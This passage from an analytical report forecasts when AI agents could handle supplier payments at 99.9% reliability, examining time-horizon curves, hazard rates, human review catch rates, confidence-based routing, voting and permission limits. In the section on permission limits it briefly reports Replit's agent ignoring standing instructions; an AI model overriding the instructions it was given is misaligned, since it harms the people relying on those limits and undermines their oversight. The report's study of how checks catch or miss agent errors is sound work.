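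The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker on the current suite. Only five of the strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of their intervals were below 2. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten models had an interval below 2, even with all pairs of runs included. The method also needs the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length, and it needs repeated runs to be independent. Runs that tend to succeed or fail together for some other reason would make the hazard look as if it rises. (AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting, though Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results personally.)

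The estimated hazard is also hard to interpret. If an agent always passed some tasks and never passed the others, passing two runs would be no harder than passing one, the multiple would be 1, and the estimated hazard would rise infinitely steeply. But an agent that always fails a task because it doesn't know how to do it isn't becoming more likely to fail as it works. Zhao accepts that *k* above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time. Reading it as a hazard within a task requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

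The paper argues convincingly that horizon curves can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Hamilton's *k* is therefore a usable description of how success varies across METR's tasks, but poor evidence about how the chance of failure changes during a task. The claim that hazards rise needs better evidence, and three studies that vary the number of steps or the length of a task might seem to provide it.

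### Studies of long runs

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, which had up to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

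The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, also showed this effect, but they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no mistakes.

That last result matters for the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing given no failure so far. For the large models, the chance of a first mistake barely rose over 100 turns, but the chance of further mistakes after the first did rise. If a single mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning only adds mistakes after the task has failed, so it doesn't make failure more likely. It matters in tasks where an agent could still recover, for instance by noticing a wrong total before transferring the money.

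Models that reason before answering may avoid self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models showed none with reasoning switched on, even when all their previous answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it got about 99.99% of steps right, the rate that the payments agent needs. The result shows that language models can reach that accuracy on a simple enough step, although adding a small number is much easier than checking a supplier's bank details.

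*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a more severe decline, based on 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models. The tasks included keeping account balances, editing a string of characters and following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven models got through two links every time. At 16 links, the best success rate was 33%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 7%. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which Mittal describes as a rising hazard.

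Accuracy can fall at later steps without the hazard rising. Mittal also finds that agents rarely recover from a mistake, so a wrong balance stays wrong and can make later steps count as errors. An agent that has a constant 5% chance of a first mistake at each of 30 steps, and never recovers, will on average be right on 76% of the first ten steps and 27% of the last ten. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the rule that fitted best was *p*^*n*, which assumes a constant hazard.

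Some of the paper's other numbers should be read with caution. The chain results are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each entry is based on only about 15 runs. Mittal projects a 42% success rate for eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 61%, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

Mittal found that shortening the history an agent could see made its decline steeper, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning. Both could be right, since an agent may need the record of its earlier correct work but be misled by the record of its earlier mistakes.

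In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on more realistic work, with 23,392 runs across 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. They conclude that success falls faster than *p*^*n* predicts because mistakes lead to further mistakes.

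Their own results mostly contradict this. To make the prediction, they treat the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as the shortest ones. On that assumption, only two of the ten models, GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted. The longer tasks actually take people at least six times as long, and with a factor of six every model did better than *p*^*n*. Hamilton found the same pattern in METR's data, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would explain it here too.

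Khanal and colleagues also cite a rise in early failures. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. But an agent that fails at the start hasn't had time to accumulate mistakes, so the long tasks were probably harder from the beginning.

The most useful result for the payments company is that performance fell much less in document processing than in software as tasks got longer. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing and from 0.90 to 0.44 in software. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length may need 15 to 25. Handling an invoice is mostly document processing, so the number of steps may be a better guide to the agent's reliability than the hour a clerk would take.

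### Testing one task at several lengths

An agent's mistakes may lead to more mistakes, so it can become more error-prone during a run. The hazard can still appear to fall when different tasks are compared, because the long tasks an agent completes are disproportionately those that suit it. To measure both effects, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, many times each. Zhao proposes using successively longer opening portions of one task. Researchers could then insert errors to test whether the agent recovers or makes more mistakes.

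The payments company could do a small version of this before it relies on any curve. It could make 5-, 20- and 80-line versions of 50 invoices and run each version five times. If the same invoices fail at every length, a clerk should handle them. If failures are scattered but increase in proportion to the number of lines, the hazard is roughly constant, and splitting long invoices won't help. If failures increase faster than that, the company should split long invoices and restart the agent for each part. It should also put a wrong total into the agent's notes halfway through some runs to test whether the agent detects the error before it pays.

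## Projecting when the requirement will be met

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to know how much the horizon must grow and how quickly it is growing. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

months to wait = doubling time in months × log2(required 50% horizon / present 50% horizon).

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. If the required horizon is eight times as long as the current one, the horizon must double three times, which takes a year with a four-month doubling time.

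To complete 99.9% of one-hour tasks, the payments agent needs a 50% horizon of 690 hours under a constant hazard, 2,900 under the log-logistic curve and 54,000 under the Weibull curve. The table below takes the present horizon to be 16 hours, as of mid-March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, METR judged that AI companies' best internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more by then.

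| Curve | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.4 | July 2027 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| Log-logistic | 7.5 | January 2028 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Weibull | 11.7 | February 2029 | February 2030 | January 2033 |

These dates are for when models would reach the required performance. The four-month column has the best support, because Metavert reports that METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. With the log-logistic curve, that interval gives dates from May 2028 to June 2029. The choice of curve matters more, since it moves the date by just over two years with a four-month doubling time.

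The calculation requires only that the whole curve stretch to longer task lengths, so a horizon of 54,000 hours makes sense even though nobody will ask an agent to do a 27-year project. Under the Weibull curve, the agent's 99.9% horizon is now about one second and has to grow to an hour. Under a constant hazard, it is now 83 seconds, so it has to grow much less.

The table is also too strict for this company because it counts every failure, while the 0.1% limit covers only lost payments. Suppose one failure in ten loses money and the rest are late payments or misdirected queries. The agent then needs an overall success rate of only 99%, and with a four-month doubling time, the log-logistic date moves from September 2028 to June 2027. The company could estimate the share of failures that lose money from its own invoice trial, which would probably improve the forecast more than a more precise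 doubling time would.

### What the dates assume

An error in the starting horizon has a limited effect on the projected dates. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a measured horizon of about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Starting from the ends of that interval instead of 16 hours would make the dates that assume a four-month doubling time about four months later or seven months earlier. Errors in the human timings have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder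 tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

The assumption that payments resemble METR's tasks is much weaker. The success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling roughly every five months. Using this real work instead of the benchmark moves the log-logistic date from September 2028 to early 2031, though invoices may well be easier than AI research.

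The formula also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. In his 2025 article for Forethought, Ord explains that horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor at every point in a task. The evidence for this covers a narrow range of success rates. In the original METR study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Going from 50% to 80% success cuts failures by a factor of 2.5, while the payments agent has to cut them by a factor of 500.

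Finally, the trend has to continue. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models' horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises. A line fitted to those years could therefore be too steep for later ones. So far, growth hasn't slowed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon grew from one hour to about twelve, doubling every three to four months.

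Progress might even be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from four months to about two, and the log-logistic date would be July 2027. That calculation probably overstates the speedup, because an index score isn't a time horizon and METR's trend already includes some of the faster months. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration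 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The trend could also break if companies choose to slow development, which the formula does not account for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown of frontier development, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the supporters.

### How long each extra nine takes

According to Ord's 2025 article, each additional nine of reliability takes about two more years. Under a constant hazard, an extra nine makes the feasible task a tenth as long. To get back to the original length, the horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the seven-month doubling time METR had then reported.

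Both of the rule's assumptions now look doubtful. Doubling times have become shorter, and Ord himself no longer assumes a constant hazard rate. The table shows how many months each extra nine of reliability takes under each combination of doubling time and hazard assumption, once failures are rare.

| Curve | Doublings per nine | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
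| Constant hazard | 3.3 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Log-logistic | 3.8 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Weibull | 5.5 | 17 | 22 | 39 |

Ord estimated that each additional nine of reliability takes two years. Updating only the doubling time to four months cuts this to 13 months. Also switching to the Weibull curve, which he now slightly prefers, raises it to 22 months. The estimate therefore stays close to two years, but only because two large corrections happen to nearly cancel.

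The same arithmetic gives the delay between agents reaching a 50% horizon of a given length and reaching a 99.9% horizon of the same length. Ord estimated this delay at about six years, though the exact figure is five and a half. With a four-month doubling time, it is just over three years under a constant hazard and just over five under the Weibull curve. Agents passed a 50% horizon of one hour in early 2025.

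A company can use the rule to estimate how long a stricter reliability requirement would delay deployment. If the finance director insisted on five nines instead of three, the log-logistic date at four months would move from September 2028 to April 2031. That's a long time to wait to avoid about ten failures in every 10,000 payments, unless each failure is ruinous.

### The Princeton group's projection

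In their post introducing the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues don't believe the current linear trend in reliability will continue, partly because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They note that if the trend did continue, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years, in early 2029, so slower progress on reliability could still be fast in absolute terms.

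A straight line is the wrong way to project an agent's failure rate because it eventually falls below zero. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks in 2026 and 5% in 2027. A straight line through those points reaches 0% in 2028 and -5% in 2029. If the failure rate instead halves every year, it is still 2.5% in 2028 and doesn't reach 0.1% until the second half of 2032.

Another problem with the line is that the group's reliability score leaves out the success rate. An agent could fail most tasks, fail the same ones every time, correctly predict each failure, and still get a perfect score. The date when the line reaches 100% is therefore not a forecast of when 99.9% of payments will go to the right account.

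The three horizon curves imply roughly what the group expects, that each nine is as hard as the last. Once failures are rare, every doubling of the horizon removes a fixed share of the remaining failures on tasks of a given length. That share is half under a constant hazard, 45% under the log-logistic curve and about a third under the Weibull. If the doubling time is steady, nines then arrive at regular intervals, so the group and the people who extrapolate METR's chart may disagree only about how long those intervals are. The group doesn't estimate how long one nine takes, but if it takes 15 months, equal difficulty is fairly good news.

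METR's fitted curves predict a failure rate on one-hour tasks of 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 9% for the early Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert dates to April 2026. That is about three-quarters of a nine (a tenfold drop in failures) in 14 months, or 19 months per nine. At the same pace, failures would reach 0.1% around May 2029. This rough estimate doesn't use the 16-hour starting point or a doubling time, but it depends on METR's tasks and on curves with wide uncertainty intervals.

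None of this tests the later nines, though, and the Princeton data can't either. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on each of 191 tasks, and an agent with three nines would fail only about once in those 955 runs.

Later nines may be harder to reach, partly because failures become scarce. At a 10% failure rate, a developer sees about 100 failures in 1,000 payments and can look for patterns. At 0.1%, the developer sees about one, and it is probably an unusual case.

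On the other hand, failures cluster, so fixing one cause can prevent many of them. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how long tasks can be if an agent must succeed on four runs in a row at least half the time. On METR's current suite, this length is about 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. If an agent were equally likely to fail every task of a given length, it would be about seven times shorter under the log-logistic curve used here. Many of an agent's failures must therefore come from tasks that it fails repeatedly. A model that learns to handle one such type of task could gain a good part of a nine of reliability in a single release, so progress may come in jumps.

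Progress also depends on what developers work on. The Princeton group suggests that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them. If so, consistency, which has improved little, might improve faster once developers train for it too. The group leaves open whether general training methods will improve every part of reliability or whether each part will need its own painstaking work. A forecast can reasonably assume by default that each additional nine of reliability is equally difficult to reach, but this is still an assumption, because no agent has reached the nines in question on these tests.

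### Measuring agents against people

One analysis of METR's data projects that the requirement will be met much sooner, because it compares agents with METR's human professionals. The professionals also fail more often on longer tasks, so the analysis draws a success curve for them too and measures the task length at which the agent's curve crosses it. The agent is more reliable than the professionals on tasks shorter than this, and less reliable on longer ones. For GPT-5, the curves crossed at about four and a half hours, although its 50% horizon was then only 2 hours 17 minutes.

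This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The analysis also argues that growth is faster than exponential. People succeed less often on longer tasks, so an agent whose success rate falls no faster than theirs can overtake them at every length, which makes the horizon infinite. The analysis projected that this would happen around mid-2026, or somewhat later if the human baseline is stronger.

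The idea behind this is sensible, because a fixed success rate can understate how quickly agents are catching up with people. On METR's human curve, people would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks, so it seems odd to require 50% or 80% from an agent before calling it as good as a person.

But the measure is extremely unstable. The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.5, so the model's human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. According to the analysis, this figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't think its professionals had strong enough incentives to finish the longest tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's curve, the same model's horizon falls to 36 minutes.

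For the payments company, the bigger problem is that METR's human standard is so low. METR's human curve gives a success rate of about 56% on one-hour tasks, while the company's clerks send 99.96% of payments to the right account. An agent could therefore be far better than METR's professionals and still send payments to the wrong account every day.

A flatter curve can also mean lower reliability on short tasks. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled, and the flatter slope raised the human-relative horizon to hundreds of billions of minutes. On the same fitted curves, the 99.9% horizon fell from about two seconds to a tenth of a second. Neither the human-relative nor the 99.9% estimates are very trustworthy, but they show that rapid growth in the human-relative horizon is not evidence that 99.9% reliability is getting closer.

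### Projecting from the agent's own failures

Once the agent is doing real work, the company can forecast from its record of failures. Engineers have done this for decades with reliability growth models, which assume that a team fixes the cause of each failure, so failures become less frequent with use. The models extend that decline into the future. They need only a log of when each failure occurred, not time horizons or human timings.

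Two of the best-known models differ in how the decline ends. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the software contains a limited number of faults, and the expected number of failures after *n* payments is

*a*(1 − e^(−*bn*)),

where *a* is the number of failures that will ever occur and *b* is the rate at which use reveals them. The Crow-AMSAA model, named for the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he developed it, has no such limit. The expected number of failures is

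*c* × *n*^*g*,

and the current failure rate is *g* times the average rate so far. If *g* is below 1, the system is improving.

Suppose clerks approve all the agent's payments for a year, and the company logs every payment that the agent would have lost. There are 20 such failures in the first 2,500 payments and another 20 in the remaining 7,500. The average failure rate for the year is 0.4%, but the agent was clearly getting better. Fitting each model to the two totals gives this:

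| | Goel-Okumoto | Crow-AMSAA |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate after 10,000 payments | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| Expected failures in the next 5,000 payments | 3 | 9 |
| Payments handled when the rate reaches 0.1% | 9,700 | 40,000 |
| Further wait | none | three years |

The Goel-Okumoto model estimates that the agent already meets the company's limit and has about four failures left, while the Crow-AMSAA model estimates that it needs three more years to meet the limit. These estimates differ as much as those from the horizon curves, and for the same reason, because the models nearly match on the past but differ in the tail. This difference is much easier for the company to settle, since Goel-Okumoto predicts about three failures over the next six months of payments and Crow-AMSAA predicts about nine.

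These models suit ordinary software better than AI agents. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can remove the fault by correcting it. If the agent misreads a supplier's credit note, the company can add an instruction or a check, but it can't be sure that the agent will obey the instruction or that the change won't cause errors on invoices the agent used to handle correctly. Some failures are also intermittent, with no single cause to remove. These keep the failure rate from falling below some minimum, which the Goel-Okumoto model doesn't include.

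The models' projections also become unreliable when conditions change. A new type of fraud can suddenly raise the failure rate. If clerks get tired and approve more bad payments, fewer failures are logged and the agent appears to improve. If the team fixes nothing, there is no reason for failures to decline, however long the log becomes.

The most common break will probably be a new model. AI companies release one every few months, and when the payments company switches, it replaces the system whose failures it has been counting. The new model may be better on average and still fail on invoices that the old one handled. The company should then start a new log instead of continuing the old curve. It should also keep every invoice that any earlier model got wrong, run the new model on all of these before the switch, and check a sample of the invoices that earlier models got right.

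## How checks on the agent change the date

The payments company's limit of 0.1% applies to money actually lost. The agent can therefore fail more often than that, provided something catches its failures before the money leaves. The residual failure rate is the rate of failures that still take effect after all checks:

residual failure rate = *f* × (1 − *d*),

where *f* is the agent's own failure rate and *d* is the share of its failures that the checks catch. If *d* is 90%, the agent can fail on 1% of payments and the company still loses only 0.1%. The agent then needs two nines instead of three.

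The table shows how much sooner agents would reach the requirement if time horizons double every four months. Like the earlier projections, it treats every failure as a lost payment.

| Share of failures caught | Failure rate allowed for the agent | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.17% | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
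| 90% | 1% | 13 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 99% | 10% | 27 months | 31 months | 45 months |

A check that catches 90% of failures moves the log-logistic date from September 2028 to June 2027 and the Weibull date from February 2030 to April 2028. A check that catches half of failures makes the dates only a few months earlier, so the forecast depends heavily on what share of failures real checks catch.

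### Human review

People who review an AI system's work often catch far fewer than 90% of its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automated checks. Participants knew that those checks covered just basic functions, yet they fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had caught the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

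A catch rate of 39% would bring the payments date forward by three to five months. The company's clerks might do better, because comparing an account number with a record is easier than finding a bug. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing how they had done on their first three tasks. But a third of their tasks had a hidden error, whereas a clerk who approves 40 payments a day from an agent that fails on 1% would see one failure every two and a half days. Attention may fade quickly when the work looks fine. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. (Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.)

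Seeing the machine's answer first can also make a reviewer worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% even among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't apply to a real product.

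Hospitals have the same problem without AI. Many require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient gets it. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses in one observational study did more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. When the first nurse's work influenced the second nurse, the check did not significantly reduce errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted mistakes, 55% of hospital staff noticed a documented allergy and 60% noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the record.

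Better review software may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the agents' work as it happens. The argument seems stronger for software than for payments, where a clerk can compare the output with a purchase order and a bank record.

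The company should have clerks look up the bank details before they see what the agent entered. It should also plant some wrong payments among the real ones and count how many the clerks stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on human oversight predates agents that do long tasks. Until the company has measured its own catch rate, a forecaster would do better to assume that clerks catch 40% to 60% of failures than to assume they catch 90%.

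### Sending doubtful cases to a clerk

Clerks could instead handle only the payments that the agent is unsure of, and do those from scratch. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formula for the whole system:

success rate = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of cases that the agent handles alone, *a* is its success rate on those, and *h* is people's success rate on the rest.

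The researchers, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, applied this to 16 agents that audited 750 patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to a reviewer. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

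However, no reviewers took part, and Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%. The payments company faces a similar limit, because its clerks lose 0.04% of ordinary payments and would probably do worse on the difficult ones.

Suppose the agent would lose 100 of the year's 10,000 payments, and clerks lose 0.2% of the payments they take over. A clerk's hour costs $65 and the agent costs $5 per payment, which gives the $60 saving used earlier. The company can choose among these thresholds:

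| Clerks take payments with confidence below | Payments they take | Lost by the agent | Lost by clerks | Residual failure rate | Yearly savings minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1% | −$1,400,000 |
| 80% | 500 | 50 | 1 | 0.51% | −$452,500 |
| 90% | 1,500 | 20 | 3 | 0.23% | $42,500 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 7 | 6 | 0.13% | $145,000 |

Even at the highest threshold, where clerks do 30% of the work, the company's losses slightly exceed its limit, and the clerks' own errors cause almost half of those losses. The example also assumes that the agent's confidence separates correct work from errors better than that of any agent on the Princeton tracker. Its discrimination score is about 0.89, while the best of the 15 agents on the tracker scored 0.75. Sorting invoices by a visible feature, such as a foreign currency, avoids relying on the agent's confidence.

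With some agents, the company also has few confidence thresholds to choose from. In the audit study, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across all its cases.

### Voting among several runs

The company could also run the agent several times on each payment and act on the answer that wins a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that answers without reasoning first.

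MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves and makes a fresh call to the model for each. The call contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system collects answers until one is ahead of every other by *k* votes, and it discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

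1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model without voting has almost no chance of finishing the task. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as MAKER did, raises it to 99.9%.

The payments agent completes 99% of payments, with ten steps at 99.9% each. By the formula, requiring a lead of two votes at every step would raise this to 99.999%, for about twice the running cost. The company could then meet its limit immediately for roughly $5 a payment.

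But the puzzle suited voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Every move was small and about equally hard, had one right answer, and required no information beyond the prompt. The errors were also close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one of the million moves took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task. They leave open how many important tasks can be split into such small steps.

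Part of the work of processing an invoice does divide this way. Several runs of the model can vote on whether the total matches the purchase order. Voting helps much less in deciding whether a letter about new bank details is genuine, because every run reads the same letter. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often, so if the model accepts a forged letter 80% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes makes the system wrong 98% of the time.

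### Why catch rates do not multiply

Two checks that each catch 90% of failures will together catch 99% only if a failure that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

Suppose 80 of the agent's 100 failures in a year are slips, such as misreading an account number. In the other 20, the agent accepts a forged notice of new bank details, and it accepts every such notice it receives that year. Each check catches every slip and half of the forgeries that reach it, so a single check catches 90% of the failures.

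| Number of checks | Payments lost if catch rates multiplied | Payments actually lost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 1 | 5 |
| Three | 0.1 | 2.5 |

If the same ten forgeries fool every check, the company loses ten payments however many checks it adds.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. A model that graded others also overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. Buying a checking model from another vendor therefore helps less than it would if the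 models' mistakes were independent.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since the pool included models that scored below 60%. Still, if models with these scores had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Its actual error rate was roughly eight times what it would have been with independent errors.

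Correlation can also make *d* fall as agents improve, which the residual failure formula doesn't show. Suppose next year's agent makes no slips but still falls for all 20 forgeries. Its failure rate has dropped from 1% to 0.2%, but the check now catches only half of its failures, so the company still loses ten payments. A forecaster who kept *d* at 90% would have expected it to lose two. Developers will probably fix the easy failures first, and those are also the ones that checks catch, so a fall in *d* is likely. The company has to measure *d* again for each new model, using that model's own failures.

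### Permission limits and delays

A limit on permissions blocks certain actions whether or not anyone notices a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes its author's website, where an agent can propose changes in a fixed format but cannot write to the live database or publish a page. The software enforces this limit, whereas the standing instructions that Replit's agent ignored relied on the agent to follow them.

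The payments company could let its agent pay only the account on file for each supplier, and let only clerks change that file. Before changing it, a clerk would phone the supplier on a number the company already had. Suppose this stops 75 of the 80 slips, because a misread account number no longer matches the file, and clerks detect 18 of the 20 forgeries. The company then loses seven payments a year instead of 100, which is within its limit. If it receives 400 genuine changes of bank details a year and each call takes 15 minutes, those calls cost $6,500. A ten-minute review of every payment would cost $108,000.

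These numbers are invented, but the advantage is probably real for payments, because most ways of losing money involve the wrong account and ordinary software can compare account numbers perfectly. The limit doesn't help if the agent pays the right supplier ten times too much, or if the file is already wrong. It also delays some correct payments, when a supplier has changed banks and nobody has updated the file. Many jobs have no single step where such a simple check would catch most of the harm. An agent that writes software needs to change many things, and few simple rules separate the harmful changes from the useful ones.

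A two-day bank hold on payments to new accounts also works as a check. If a daily reconciliation finds half of the misdirected payments during the hold, the hold has a *d* of 50%. The hold only helps if someone looks for errors during those two days, because an unpaid supplier may not complain for weeks. A longer hold would catch more, but if it made 400 payments a year late at $100 each, it would cost $40,000 a year. Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before, during and across an agent's actions, since each catches different failures. Layers help most when they rely on different information, as a phone call and an account comparison do.

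### When checking costs too much

The company's net saving per payment is

*s* − *v* − *f* × (1 − *d*) × *L*,

where *s* is the saving before any checks ($60), *v* is the cost of checking and *L* is the loss from a failure ($20,000). For an agent that fails on 1% of payments, the options look like this:

| Check on every payment | Cost of check | Share caught | Expected loss | Net saving per payment |
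|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $200 | −$140 |
| Ten-minute review, usual attention | $11 | 40% | $120 | −$71 |
| Ten-minute review, careful and independent | $11 | 90% | $20 | $29 |
| Clerk repeats the whole job | $65 | 99% | $2 | −$7 |

Having a clerk repeat the job catches nearly all failures, but it loses money because the company pays for both a clerk and an agent to do the same work. A check that catches 90% of failures saves the company money only if it costs less than $40, or about 37 minutes of a clerk's time.

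Checking also lowers the tolerable rate of lost payments, because the company limits losses to a third of savings. A ten-minute review cuts the saving from $60 to $49, so the tolerable rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.08%. The stricter limit delays deployment by one or two months, which offsets part of the time gained from the review.

Automatic checks are cheaper, but Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which would add another $5 per payment here. When the agent fails on 1% of payments, a $5 check pays for itself if it catches 2.5% of the failures. A check can therefore be well worth buying even if it hardly changes the deployment date.

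Human review becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. A ten-minute review that catches 90% of failures prevents $180 of losses per payment when the agent fails 1% of the time, but only $18 when it fails 0.1% of the time. Below a failure rate of about 0.06%, the review costs more than it saves. The company should then stop reviewing every payment but keep the phone calls about new bank details, which cover their cost if they stop one forgery a year.

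## How much testing would prove it

Before the payments company lets the agent work without review, it needs evidence that the agent loses at most one payment in 1,000. The time it takes to collect that evidence is the gap between the performance date and the demonstration date.

### Counting failure-free payments

If an agent loses a share *q* of payments and its failures are independent, it has a (1 − *q*)^*n* chance of handling *n* payments without a loss. The company can choose *n* so that an agent right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

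*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), or roughly 3 / *q*.

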